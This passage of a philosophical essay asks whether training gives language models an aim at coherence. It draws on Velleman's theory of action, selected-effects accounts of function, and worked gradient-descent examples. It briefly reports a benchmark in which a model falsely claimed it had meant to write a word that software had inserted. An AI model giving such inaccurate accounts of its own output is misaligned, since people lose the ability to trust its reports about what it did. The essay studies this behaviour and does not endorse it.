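# Does training give an AI model a real aim at coherence, or only the appearance of one?

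## What is being asked when we ask whether a model aims at coherence?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one small piece at a time. These models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and most of what they produce is coherent. For example, the end of an answer fits its beginning, and a character in a story keeps her name. The question is whether the models in any sense aim at this coherence or only reproduce the writing of people who do. It belongs to the philosophy of mind and of action as much as to computer science. It arises partly because some philosophers trace a thing's purposes to the process that selected it, and training a model looks at least a little like selection.

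The behavior to explain is that language models sometimes correct themselves partway through an answer. *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026) reports that a model, asked which river flows through the German city of Braunschweig, named the Oder and then added in the same sentence that "the Oder River does not flow through Braunschweig". The paper notes that the retraction is correct but the repair is incomplete, because the model never named the right river, the Oker. Other repairs are complete. For *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers planted errors in partial solutions to mathematics problems and had several models continue from there. One continuation read, "However, the problem states that the discount is 30%, not 50%." Even models not advertised as trained to check their own work made such corrections,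 and on one set of problems two of them recovered about as well as a model built for step-by-step reasoning.

There are two rival explanations for why a model writes "however" after contradicting itself. On the selection account, training kept the changes to the network that prevented contradictions or led to their repair, so the "however" comes from machinery that exists to keep the text coherent. On the imitation account, the model has learned what people write. People who notice that they have contradicted themselves write "however" or "wait", and a model that predicts their writing well will put the same word in the same place. The model then reproduces the outward sign of an aim that only the people have.

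The river sentence fits both accounts. *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* compares it with a passage in the first letter to the Corinthians, where the apostle Paul, dictating, plays down how many people he baptised in Corinth and then remembers one more household. Nobody doubts that Paul wanted to get his story right. The model's sentence has the same form, and that form is a reader's only evidence of whether the model had a similar aim.

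Apologies are no better as evidence. In the experiments of *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), software secretly replaced every "the" in a model's answer with another word and let the model continue from the altered text. One model, asked how many days there are in a week, answered seven. The software then replaced its next "the" with "Rowboat", and the model said that it had meant to write "That's all!" and that the mistake was its own. This was false, because the software replaces only "the", so that was the word the model had written. A model's remarks about what it meant are therefore poor evidence of an aim. These false remarks don't refute the selection account, though, since machinery for keeping a text coherent would also have to deal with a word that doesn't fit.

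### How a language model comes to write

Both accounts depend on what happens in training. A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its core is a neural network, a long calculation that depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in the tokens so far and estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "There are seven days in a", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "week".

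The weights start out random, so the network's forecasts are useless. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the network over a very large amount of existing text and compare each forecast with the token that actually follows. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the actual token. If *p* was 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1; if it was 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. Gradient descent then changes every weight slightly in the direction that most reduces the average penalty, and the process repeats until the penalty stops falling. The formula contains no term for coherence, since the penalty depends only on the probability that the network gave to what the writer wrote.

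Pretraining produces a system that will continue any text in the style of its source, including arguments on a forum. Developers usually then train it, with the same penalty, on example conversations in which an assistant answers well. Next, in preference training, human raters or a model standing in for them compare answers to the same question, and developers adjust the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model makes whole attempts at a task, such as writing a computer program, and a checker scores them. Training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely without showing the model a correct solution. The two methods overlap because developers often do preference training by reinforcement learning, with the raters' approval as the reward.

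When a user asks the finished model a question, the network computes its forecast, and the software picks a token from it, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. The network then runs again on the longer text, so the model's own words become part of its input. This is how the end of the Braunschweig sentence could respond to the beginning. The weights do not change during this process, and *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) notes that users cannot change them in conversation. Any disposition to repair contradictions must therefore have been in the model before the conversation began.

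### Three things called coherence

A text is coherent when its parts fit together without contradiction or loss of thread. Textual coherence is a property of the text and doesn't require a single author. Fifty strangers can edit an encyclopedia article until it is coherent, although no one person ever had all of it in mind.

Consistency over time is a property of a speaker. Someone who swears on Monday that he has never been to Leeds and on Friday describes his flat there has contradicted himself, even if each statement is coherent on its own. Chatbots have trouble with this kind of consistency. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) collects ChatGPT's replies to students, including "I apologize for any confusion, but the correct answer is b) Mac", which contradicted its earlier answer. Often the student, rather than ChatGPT, catches the error. *The Narrative Continuity Test* sets a stricter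 standard: the system should recognise the conflict unprompted, explain it, and revise its position in a way that lasts through later turns. In the paper's example, a model suggests aspirin for pain and, a turn later, nitrofurantoin for cystitis. To pass, the model would have to point out unprompted that such drugs can damage the red blood cells of people who lack the enzyme G6PD, change its advice, and keep to that restriction in later turns. According to the paper, current models often hedge once and then assert the same thing confidently a little later.

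An agent has self-intelligibility when it acts in ways that make sense to it in light of its conception of itself. This covers everything the agent does, not only what it says.

### Velleman's aim of action

The idea comes from the American philosopher J. David Velleman. In *Responses to Critics* (2014), he gives the example of a person who is crying uncontrollably, then gets a grip and settles down to have a good cry. The tears may look the same, but crying is now something he does rather than something that happens to him. According to Velleman, he now knows what he is crying about, sees crying as the thing that makes sense, and continues partly for that reason. If he had been unable to think of anything to cry about, the tears would have tapered off. Grief is still his main motive. The drive toward self-understanding acts on his other motives, reinforcing behaviour that makes sense to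 him and restraining behaviour that doesn't.

Velleman holds that this drive distinguishes action from mere behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes a family of theories that start by asking what makes something an action, and Velleman's answer is a constitutive aim. Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, calls an aim constitutive of a kind of thing if every instance has the aim, and having it is part of what makes something an instance. In his example, a person who moves chess pieces legally but makes no effort toward checkmate isn't really playing chess, though he counts playing to lose as a more complex variant of the game. On Velleman's view, self-understanding is to action what checkmate is to chess. The aim is to do things only if they make sense, and agents still need some other motive for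 doing them.

The argument, as Katsafanas reconstructs it, begins from the observation that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to watch themselves. A man walking to his office doesn't study his feet to find out where he is going. On this view, the best explanation is that people want to know what they are doing, and get this knowledge by forming an expectation of what they will do next. Their desire to know what they are doing then inclines them to act as they expect, which makes the expectation true. Somebody who wants coffee, for example, will understand himself if he fetches a cup, but not if he pours the pot down the sink. If every intentional action comes about this way, a desire for self-knowledge lies behind each one and is part of what makes it an action. The argument depends on this being the best explanation, but one could instead say that we know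 our actions without watching ourselves because we decided on them, with no extra desire at work.

Velleman's earlier paper *The Possibility of Practical Reason* (1996) shows how the special aim relates to ordinary ones. He imagines that a child knocks a glass off a table and someone catches it before fully realising that it is falling. On another occasion, an older child calls "Here, catch!" Both catches have the goal of saving the glass, but only the second is an action in the full sense, because the catcher knows beforehand that he will make it and makes it because he knows this. Velleman calls the constitutive aim autonomy, or conscious control, in this paper, and intelligibility in later work. He argues that it cannot be one of the agent's ends, because only an agent has ends and this aim is supposed to make an agent out of something that was not yet one. He therefore describes it as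 "subagential".

If a thing can have an aim before it is an agent, one might look for that aim in a machine. Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, does so with a robot borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The robot emits a running autobiography of a character named Gilbert. Dennett, who thinks the self is a useful fiction, used the example to show that a story about a self can be composed without one. Velleman adds that such a robot could also make its life match its story, for example by going into the closet after announcing that it will. Suppose one routine is steering the robot toward the supply closet for batteries and another toward the library for a book. Naming one destination in the story adds to the robot's motivation to go there, which settles where it goes unless the other routine is much stronger. The storytelling part picks the continuation that best fits the story so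 far. If the robot has just reported that it is locked in and getting frightened, that part would pick breaking down the door over backing up its hard disk. Velleman concludes that this robot would decide for reasons and have as much free will as a human being.

Velleman's theory is relevant to language models because they produce running stories, and on his theory a storyteller of the right sort is an agent. For this purpose it doesn't matter much whether the theory is true of people, since Velleman says his account would still show how agency is possible if human beings turned out to lack the motive it describes. He grants that the psychological evidence for the motive is mostly indirect. He cites a study in which people who had predicted that they would vote turned out in greater numbers than average, and he takes them to have been living up to their own story. On that comparison alone,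 though, they may simply have been keener voters. It is also doubtful that every human action aims at coherence, because people sometimes deliberately set out to do what makes no sense even to them.

A model could aim at writing coherent text without having Velleman's aim of making its own conduct intelligible. Gilbert's storytelling part keeps the story consistent with itself, but it also keeps the story consistent with the robot's life, both by reporting what the robot does and by getting the robot to do what it has reported. Without that link, it would only be writing fiction. A model that writes a flawless tale about a lighthouse keeper makes the keeper's conduct intelligible, but this doesn't make its own conduct intelligible. It is also possible to understand one's own conduct without aiming at coherent text. A poet who deliberately writes gibberish, for example, may know exactly what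 she is doing and why.

The two aims come closest where a model writes about itself in the middle of a task. One of the continuations in the planted-error experiments contained the words "let me double-check that". If a fresh calculation follows, the model has done what it said it would do, as Gilbert does when he goes to the closet. For Velleman's aim to be present, though, the model would need some conception of itself as checking, and a drive to act in keeping with that conception would have to be part of why it recalculated. It might instead have recalculated because fresh calculations usually follow such sentences in its training text, and a transcript alone can't show which explanation is correct.

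### Grades of aim

In the broadest sense, an aim is whatever makes a process count as succeeding or failing at bringing something about. Such aims come in grades, and a model might have one grade but lack the next.

Of intentions, desires, goals and functions, intentions require the most. Someone who intends to catch the 6:15 train has settled on doing so, arranges the afternoon around it, and changes the plan on hearing that the train isn't running. A desire involves less commitment, since someone can want a cigarette all day and not light one. Intentions and desires, in their ordinary forms, belong to creatures with some grasp of what they intend or want. A system may have a goal without that grasp. The goal belongs to the whole system and explains the sequence of its outputs. If a chess program gives up a bishop on move twenty and wins the queen on move twenty-three, its goal of winning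 the game explains both moves, whether or not the program wants anything. A function can belong to just one part of a system. The iris has the function of narrowing the pupil in bright light, and something has gone wrong if the pupil stays wide, even though the iris has no goal and its owner rarely thinks about it.

These grades imply quite different claims about the Braunschweig answer. If the model had an intention, it had decided to give a consistent account of the river and saw that it was failing. If it had a goal of coherence, it would reach coherence in different ways across many answers. A function could be as modest as a part of the network that responds to contradictions, provided training kept that part because of this response. Philosophers call such an effect a selected function.

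We also need to ask whose aim it is. Singh, in *What's in an Aim?*, objects that writers on constitutive aims confuse the aims of agents with the aims of actions. If an aim is a motivational state, only the agent can have it. It is easy to make the same mistake by saying "the answer aims at coherence", since an answer has no motives. The company that trained the model presumably wants coherent answers, but that doesn't give the model an aim, just as a watchmaker's hope of a sale doesn't give the watch one. The remaining candidates are the network and the character its text portrays, which can differ as Dennett thought Gilbert and the robot did. The assistant who admits a mistake about a rowboat may have intentions in the sense that characters in novels have them, while the network that produced the apology has at most a function.

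## When does a history of selection create a function, and is gradient descent such a history?

If the network that wrote the Braunschweig sentence has a function, something must have given it one. The heart has a function although nobody designed it, and philosophers of biology have had to explain how that is possible. Their mainstream answer, the selected-effects theory, is that a part of an animal has the function of doing whatever earlier parts of its kind did that led natural selection to keep them. For a network, the obvious counterpart of natural selection is gradient descent. Whether gradient descent can also give things functions depends on which features of natural selection matter to the theory, and philosophers worked these out with the help of some odd counterexamples.

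### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

The American philosopher Larry Wright gave the idea its first developed philosophical defence in the 1970s. According to his formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out, the function of X is Z if having X there results in Z and X is there because it results in Z. For example, the honeybee's stinger is for protecting the colony because stingers protect colonies and bees have them for that reason. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, uses this example to show that a statement of function is an explanation. A father who tells his son that the stinger is for protecting the colony is telling him why bees have one, so he misleads the boy if protection had nothing to do with it.

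An effect seems to come too late to explain its own cause. The biologist Francisco Ayala had addressed this problem in 1970 by arguing that today's stingers exist because of what earlier stingers did. Wright left natural selection out of his formula so that it would also cover tools, and even the functions that creationists attribute to organs. The "because it does Z" in his second clause can therefore refer to what X did, does or will do, as when a new corkscrew is in the drawer because of the corks it will pull.

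This breadth means that Wright's formula assigns functions where there seem to be none. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a laboratory hose that leaks a poisonous gas, which knocks out every scientist who comes to mend it. Knocking out scientists is a result of the leak, and the leak is still there because it knocks them out, so by Wright's formula that is its function. In Garson's similar examples, obesity encourages people to sit still, which keeps them obese, and the backwash a stick creates in a stream may keep it pinned to a rock. Wright himself later conceded a counterexample in which a man grips an electrified pole and cannot let go because of the current. By the formula, his grip has the function of letting electricity run through him.

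Wright repaired his account by requiring that the effect be a "virtue", which in the case of natural selection means that it is adaptive. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, working independently in the 1980s, required selection instead. On their view, a thing's function is to produce the effect for which selection favoured things of its type. Selection did not favour the leak over other leaks for gassing people better, so the leak has no function. Nor did selection favour obesity over some other condition for keeping people in their chairs.

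### Malfunction and side effects

The appeal to selection also explains how a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. Wright's first clause fits these cases awkwardly, because a broken thing doesn't produce the result it is supposed to produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man whose pineal gland cannot secrete the hormone melatonin. Secreting melatonin is still the gland's function, because earlier glands secreted it and that is why people have them. So we can call the man's gland defective and not merely unusual. Neander's 1991 definition accordingly leaves out the first clause and says that an organ's function is whatever organs of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors, or their relatives, to leave descendants, and so led natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ.

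An aim at coherence would likewise have to be something the model could fail at. Suppose a model says that Braunschweig lies on the Oder, contradicts itself two sentences later and continues without correcting itself. If some part of the network has the function of catching contradictions, that part has failed, whether or not any reader notices. Otherwise, the answer is bad only by the reader's standards.

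A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, which doctors find useful. Elber-Dorozko explains in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience* that, on the selected-effects view, the noise isn't what hearts are for because only the pumping helped to bring today's animals into existence. Philosophers say there was selection *of* thumping organs, because the organs that survived happened to thump, but selection *for* pumping. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024) point out in *Biological functions are causes, not effects* that animals inherit red hearts as reliably as hearts that pump, so a theory that gave a function to everything inherited would have to count being red as a function of the heart. They direct this objection only at loose versions of the theory, not at those that require selection for an effect.

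Elber-Dorozko adds a thought experiment that applies well to language models. A scientist who has never seen a light bulb notices that it gives off heat and models it as a radiator. This works well, since both objects heat up when connected to electricity. But she has missed that the bulb's makers designed it for light, which is why it contains a thin wire in a glass tube. Coherence might likewise be something a language model reliably produces while its parts are there for another reason.

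A trait can also lose its function. Penguins descend from birds whose forelimbs natural selection favoured for flight, but a penguin's flipper isn't malfunctioning when it fails to produce flight. Some philosophers, including Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith, therefore tie function to recent selection. On this view, the order of a language model's training stages would matter, because a part that pretraining kept for one effect could acquire a different function if preference training later kept it for another.

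### Selection without offspring

Neander wrote her definition for physiology, and as it stands it cannot apply to a neural network, which has neither genes nor ancestors in the relevant sense. Other versions are less tied to evolution. Millikan allowed that learned behaviour such as the handshake can have a function, because people repeat and copy the behaviours that work. But she restricted this basic kind of function to things produced by something like copying. Garson objects that this restriction leaves out synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to one another. Synapses do not reproduce, but which ones survive depends on what they do.

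His main example comes from experiments on kittens by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel in the 1960s. In a normal cat, about 80 per cent of the cells in the visual part of the brain respond to either eye. When Hubel and Wiesel deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye for their first few months, the vast majority of these cells came to respond only to the other eye. Disuse alone does not seem to explain this, because kittens that spent those months in complete darkness, using neither eye, still had nearly the normal proportion of cells that responded to either eye. In the first kittens, the connections from the working eye had apparently driven the others out. One hypothesis is that synapses compete for a chemical that they need to survive and that the receiving cell makes in limited amounts.

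Garson defines a function as the activity that contributed to a thing's "differential reproduction or its differential retention" within a biological population. The brain can therefore acquire functions that evolution never gave it. For example, one part of a reader's brain responds especially to strings of letters that follow the spelling rules of the reader's language. Writing is too recent for natural selection to have produced this response, yet neuroscientists say the area's function is to recognise words. Garson's definition allows them to be right, provided that the area's connections were retained over others because they helped with reading.

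Garson does not extend this to all learning in the brain. He classes much of it as construction, which he associates with the psychologist Donald Hebb. When one cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger, without any other connection having to weaken. Garson holds that construction can amplify existing functions but not create new ones. Nearly every connection that depends on activity strengthens itself in this way. If that were enough to create a function, the cells that fire together in an epileptic seizure would have the function of producing seizures, which is the same kind of counterexample as Boorse's leak.

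On his account, the two processes differ in whether the items form a population, meaning that they affect one another's chances of persisting. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but one rock's survival doesn't affect another's, so the rocks are not a population and the hard ones have no function. Members of a population usually compete for something scarce, but they don't have to. For example, two synapses on the same cell might strengthen each other while one of them benefits more.

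As Butlin (2022) reports in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the British philosopher Nicholas Shea lists the processes that confer functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback, instead of looking for a single definition strict enough to exclude the gas leak. Each of these processes can stabilise a feature, which means that the feature persists because of its effects, and producing those effects is then its function. For example, a child who has learned to tie her laces has a habit that lasted because it kept her shoes on. Shea includes learning because, like natural selection, it is a way in which nature builds complex systems that bring about results robustly. This appeal to robust results also answers the complaint that his list excludes the leak simply by omitting it. A leak that happens to protect itself brings about nothing robustly, since one person in a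 well-sealed gas mask could stop it.

### One step of gradient descent

Suppose a network has a vocabulary of two tokens, "Oker" and "Oder", and one weight for each. It has to predict the word that follows "The river through Braunschweig is the". Each weight is its token's logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. Both logits start at 0. A token's probability is *e* (about 2.72) raised to the power of its logit, divided by the sum of these values for both tokens. Since *e*⁰ is 1, each token starts with a probability of 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5.

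The training text continues with "Oker", so the penalty is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Gradient descent uses the slope of the penalty with respect to each logit, which is how fast the penalty would rise if the logit rose a little. The slope is the token's probability minus 1 for the correct token, here −0.5, and just the probability for any other token, here 0.5. Gradient descent multiplies each slope by the step size, which is 1 in this example, and subtracts the result from the logit. The logit of "Oker" becomes 0.5 and that of "Oder" becomes −0.5. The probability of "Oker" is now *e*^0.5 divided by (*e*^0.5 + *e*^−0.5), which is 1.65/2.26, or about 0.73, and the penalty has fallen to about 0.31. A second step on the same sentence moves the logits to roughly 0.77 and −0.77 and raises the probability to 0.82.

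A real network computes its logits from billions of weights, and we can use the same calculus to find how much each weight contributed to the penalty.

It is hard to say what this step selected. There was one network, and it left no copies. Nobody tried the logits 0.5 and −0.5 against any others before adopting them, and the opposite pair, which would have made "Oder" the likelier word, never existed. In these respects the step looks nothing like the history of the stinger. But the weights changed because of their effects. The old weights gave the right word only half the probability, and the size and direction of the change depended on that. The new weights easily satisfy Wright's formula, with its tenseless "does", because they are there because they make "Oker" more probable.

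A programmer could have reached the same weights by breeding. She makes four copies of the untrained network and raises or lowers each copy's two logits by 0.5, so that every combination occurs once. The two copies whose logits moved together still give "Oker" a probability of 0.5, while the other two give it 0.27 and 0.73. She keeps the copy that gives it 0.73 and deletes the rest. This procedure involves variation, competition and survival, so a selected-effects theorist who accepts artificial selection should grant that the surviving logits have the function of making "Oker" probable. Those logits are 0.5 and −0.5, the same values that gradient descent produced without any competing copies. A theorist who says that only the bred network has a function must therefore hold that the deleted copies make the difference.

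### Do the missing rivals matter?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether language models have inner states that represent the world. One family of theories they consider is teleosemantics, on which what a state represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. They describe training as a form of artificial selection in which weights that reduce prediction error are more likely to stay. A configuration of weights gets its function from its part in reducing that error. They acknowledge that mutations are random while training adjusts weights in the direction of a lower penalty. But they say this difference does not seem relevant to teleosemantic theories, because either way an optimising process gives us a clear sense of a goal and of what counts as normal or abnormal pursuit of it.

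Gradient descent moves a model toward a minimum of its loss, but rainwater running off a hill also moves toward a minimum, and the puddle it forms has no function. If gradient descent creates functions and gravity doesn't, something other than movement toward a minimum must explain the difference.

Butlin's comparison of learning with natural selection helps fill the gap. He finds five elements in both: something whose features can persist or change, an environment, inputs from the environment, outputs, and feedback that determines which features persist. The table applies his scheme to animals and a language model in pretraining.

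| Element | Natural selection | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| What has the features | A population, with its traits | A network, with its weights |
| Environment | The place where the animals live | The training text |
| Input | The conditions that a new generation meets | The text so far |
| Output | What the traits lead the animals to do | The forecast of the next token |
| Feedback | How many offspring the animals leave | The actual next token, and the penalty |

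The network produces outputs that are marked as better or worse, and the marks determine how it changes. The puddle has no such loop. Butlin's example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that sorts pictures into a thousand categories. Some pattern of activity in it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training tends to preserve the weights through which that pattern leads to the label "panda". So AlexNet has the function of classifying images, although Butlin denies that it has a goal.

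Butlin admits that the analogy is imperfect. It is weakest in the fourth row, because his scheme involves outputs that affect the environment. An animal that digs a burrow changes the place where it lives, but a forecast leaves the training text unchanged, and its only consequence is the penalty. Still, this kind of loop can produce improvements that accumulate. The two-token network went from 0.5 to 0.73 to 0.82, whereas a leaking hose never gets better at gassing people. Butlin gives this cumulative improvement as one of his reasons for extending functions to learning.

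Gradient descent nevertheless fails Garson's test as he words it. The two-token step counts as construction rather than selection because it was directed, changed the network as needed, and eliminated nothing. Garson also confines his theory to biological populations. But it is less clear that his reason for the test applies to gradient descent. He wanted to avoid assigning functions to things that merely perpetuate themselves. Under Hebb's rule, for example, a connection grows stronger because it was active, whether or not the activity did any good. Gradient descent doesn't strengthen a connection merely for being active. If a very active connection pushed the forecast towards "Oder", the step weakens it.

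There is even some competition in the example. The two logits add up to 0 before and after the step, so "Oder" loses whatever "Oker" gains. Some of the brain models Garson discusses similarly hold the total strength of a cell's inputs constant, so one synapse can strengthen only if others weaken. The comparison is limited, however, because no logit is eliminated. The logit for "Oder" can rise again when the model trains on the next sentence about Frankfurt an der Oder.

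García-Valdecasas and Deacon make the sharpest case for the opposite view. They argue that selection requires a surplus, such as more offspring, antibodies or synapses than will survive. By that standard, a gradient step is not selection. They also deny that functions come from selection, even when it is real. On their account, natural selection only filters traits, while the organism does the physical work of producing variants and staying alive. They also see a regress in explaining function by history, because the function of your heart would depend on the success of earlier hearts, which could succeed only because they already worked. They propose instead that function is the work an organism does, moment by moment, to maintain and reproduce itself.

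The point about surplus seems right, and it is a good reason to be careful with the word "selection" when describing pretraining. But Millikan and Neander appealed to selection to explain a part by its effects without giving functions to things like the leak. If learning from feedback can do both without a surplus, as Shea and Butlin think, then a surplus is only one way of getting a function. The complaint about the sieve hardly applies to gradient descent, which computes and makes each change to the weights rather than filtering variants that already exist. Gradient descent therefore explains how the new weights arose as well as why they stayed.

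A defender of selected effects can say that the regress stops. The earliest hearts pumped before pumping was their function, and it became the function of hearts only once it had affected which animals survived. García-Valdecasas and Deacon themselves quote Garson as saying that nothing in biology has a function until it has been through a few rounds of selection. Likewise, an untrained network gives "Oker" a probability of 0.5 without having a function. Under García-Valdecasas and Deacon's own proposal, language models would have no function of the biological kind, however they were trained, because a network does nothing to keep itself in existence.

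Another objection is that most selected-effects theories look back to what a thing or its ancestors *did*, and the logits 0.5 and −0.5 had done nothing when the step created them. The calculation only predicted what they would do. This is a fair objection to calling one step a history, but a training run has many steps. Once a forecast is nearly right, the slope is close to zero. If "Oker" has a probability of 0.99, the next step moves each logit by only 0.01. The weights then stay roughly where they are because they have been producing good forecasts, and if they began to do harm, training would move them. Other weights stay put because they make no difference to any forecast, and these have no function. They are like the shapes of people's ears, which parents pass on although most of the variation has no effect on hearing or reproduction.

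Gradient descent creates functions if features only need to persist because of their effects under feedback, but not if variants must compete and some must be eliminated. The first reading is more convincing. Suppose one network is bred by selection among variants, another is trained by gradient descent, and both end up with the same weights. In both cases, the weights are there because they make the right word probable. A historical theory does allow identical things to differ in function, and it denies functions to a perfect replica of a person that came about by chance. But it denies them because the replica has no history that explains its parts by their effects, and the trained network has such a history.

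The dispute doesn't matter for some parts of a model's development, because those parts involve real rivals. Elber-Dorozko describes how Yamins and colleagues built their 2014 model of object recognition by training the weights through small corrections, but also by comparing a variety of network designs and keeping the one that performed best. Choosing among designs is selection by any definition. It explains why the researchers kept that network rather than another, but it explains little about any particular part inside it.

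Reinforcement learning favours some of the model's own attempts over others. Each change to the weights is still a directed step of the kind in the example, but Garson's discussion of drug addiction suggests that this need not matter. Addicts come to repeat drug-taking in preference to other things, and he holds that this differential reinforcement is enough to give the behaviour a function, even if every change in the underlying synapses turns out to be construction. By analogy, a way of answering that is reinforced over others the model tried would have a function even by Garson's strict standard, if we set aside his restriction to biology. This argument doesn't apply to pretraining, because the model tries nothing out there.

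A trained network can still do something well without that being one of its functions. Elber-Dorozko argues that neuroscientists are too quick to treat brains and artificial networks as products of similar histories, because physical and developmental constraints also shaped brains, and many of the brain's abilities come from selection for something else. People can play chess, for example, but their brains did not evolve for chess. Training changes nearly every weight in a language model, so the fact that training shaped a feature is no evidence that the feature has a particular function. For each effect, one has to ask whether it helps explain why training kept the weights that produce it.

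### What the designers meant

Most artefacts get their functions from a simpler source, the intentions of their designers or users. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when people say that a laptop's trackpad has the function of moving the cursor, they may mean that its designer or user intended it to do that. García-Valdecasas and Deacon make the same point about a screwdriver, which was made for turning screws, so opening paint cans is an incidental use, however well it works. They also say that in selective breeding, the breeder's goal determines which traits count as useful. A watchmaker's intention that a watch should tell the time gives it a function, but his hope of selling it does not.

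If a company trains a language model to write coherent answers, then coherent writing is one of the model's functions, as timekeeping is a watch's, and an incoherent answer is a malfunction. This function shows little about the model itself, because the standard is primarily the company's and applies to the model only because the company had that purpose. A function that came from the training process would depend on why the weights are there, not on what anyone wanted. The difference matters especially to philosophers who use functions to explain how thoughts come to be about things. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, their explanation would be circular if the functions depended on somebody's thoughts.

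Intentions and training history usually agree, because developers choose the penalty as a means to what they want, but they can conflict when something goes wrong. Suppose a programmer types a plus where a minus belongs, so that every step raises the penalty instead of lowering it. In the two-token network, the logit of "Oker" falls to −0.5, that of "Oder" rises to 0.5, and the probability of the right word drops to 0.27. The network malfunctions by the developers' intentions, since they meant it to forecast well, but it works perfectly by its history, since its weights are there because they make the right word improbable.

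We don't have to choose between the verdicts. Garson finds the same sort of conflict in addiction. According to some researchers, the brain's dopamine system evolved to reinforce behaviour that leads to food and sex. Addiction gives the system a second function, sustaining the drug-taking, which conflicts with the first. A part can have functions from several sources, so when we call it defective we have to say by which standard.

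Functions based on a history of selection can also differ from those based on designers' intentions when nobody foresaw what training would produce. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, a small network that Li and colleagues trained on sequences of Othello moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or the fact that there was a board. The researchers could then read the state of each of the 64 squares from the network's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When they altered that activity, the network's predicted moves changed to match. If training shaped these internal states because tracking the board improves the predictions, then tracking the board is their function by history. But the designers intended only the predictions, so their intentions don't make board-tracking a function unless we say that whatever serves an intended purpose shares that purpose.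 The same would be true of any part of ChatGPT or Claude that catches contradictions, if no engineer put it there.

Design can also supply a function without training. If an engineer set the weights of the two-token network to 0.5 and −0.5 by hand, the result would be the same network with no training history. Its weights would still be for making "Oker" probable, just as a screwdriver is for turning screws, because the engineer chose them for that purpose.

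Millikan's idea of derived functions connects the two sources. A chameleon on an unfamiliar background may show a pattern that no chameleon has shown before. Natural selection can't have favoured that pattern, but it did favour the skin mechanism that produces patterns to hide the animal, so the new pattern has a derived function of concealment. Butlin similarly notes that learning is always a product of natural selection or design, so forms of learning have functions of their own. If the training procedure has a function, the weights it produces could derive theirs from it, even if gradient descent is not a form of selection.

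Garson worries that it is often unclear which mechanism gives something its derived function. The word-reading area of the brain might get its function from a mechanism for recognising shapes, one for communicating, or one for tracking regularities of any kind, and he sees no obvious way to decide between them. Training a language model raises the same difficulty. Its developers designed the procedure to lower a penalty, which they wanted to do in order to make a model that people would find useful. The weights could derive the function of predicting the next token from the first aim and the function of giving useful answers from the second, but neither is in itself the function of being coherent.

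## What does training select for: coherence, probable text or approval?

A network's weights have many effects at once. When the network finishes a sentence well, it lowers the penalty, produces a likely word, continues the writer's line of thought and satisfies the reader. To find out which of these effects is the weights' selected function, we have to separate coherence from the effects that usually come with it. Philosophers have long used the frog as an example for this kind of separation.

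### What the frog is snapping at

A frog snaps its tongue at small dark things that fly past. These are usually flies, but the frog will also snap at a lead pellet flicked past it. Whether a frog that swallows the pellet has failed depends on whether the snapping is for catching flies or for catching small dark things.

The ancestors of today's frogs caught flies and small dark things in the same snaps. There was selection *of* frogs that caught small dark things, but selection *for* catching whatever kept those frogs alive. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses Shea's method for identifying what that was, which is to look for the property that explains why the habit lasted. The habit lasted because small dark things were usually flies or other food. In a pond full of drifting soot, the same habit would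 have starved the frogs. Since being food explains the snapping and being dark doesn't, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

"Flies" and "food" are different answers, since a nutritious beetle is food but not a fly. Williams leaves both open. Food, in turn, mattered only because well-fed frogs left more offspring. This is the indeterminacy problem, where one history of selection seems to fit several descriptions of what the selection was for. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor pressed it hard, arguing that natural selection favours a frog for the flies it eats, however we describe them.

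The problem is less serious when one effect is a means to another. A frog's tongue feeds the frog by catching flies, so nobody has to choose between the two functions. The problem is more serious when two properties merely occur together, as darkness and food value do in a pond. Then we have to ask what would have happened if one had occurred without the other. This is easier to answer for language models than for frogs, because developers know the formula that provides the feedback, and the training text contains many passages that have either coherence or probability but not both.

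### Pretraining and the muddled speaker

The pretraining penalty, averaged over a text of *N* tokens, is −(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the probability the network gave to the *i*th token. Most writing is coherent, so a network that predicts it well will usually continue a text coherently. To test whether coherence itself affects the penalty, we need text from a writer or speaker who is incoherent.

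In a hypothetical set of transcripts, a man who is confused about times says that his train left at six, and a little later says "My train left at". The next word is "nine", which contradicts him, in 60 per cent of the transcripts and "six" in the other 40 per cent. One network gives "nine" a probability of 60 per cent. Another favours consistency with his earlier statement and gives "nine" only 10 per cent.

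| Probability given to "nine" | Penalty when he says "nine" | Penalty when he says "six" | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 10 per cent | 2.30 | 0.11 | 1.42 |

The average weights the "nine" column by 0.6 and the "six" column by 0.4. The more coherent network has more than twice the penalty because it predicts this man less accurately.

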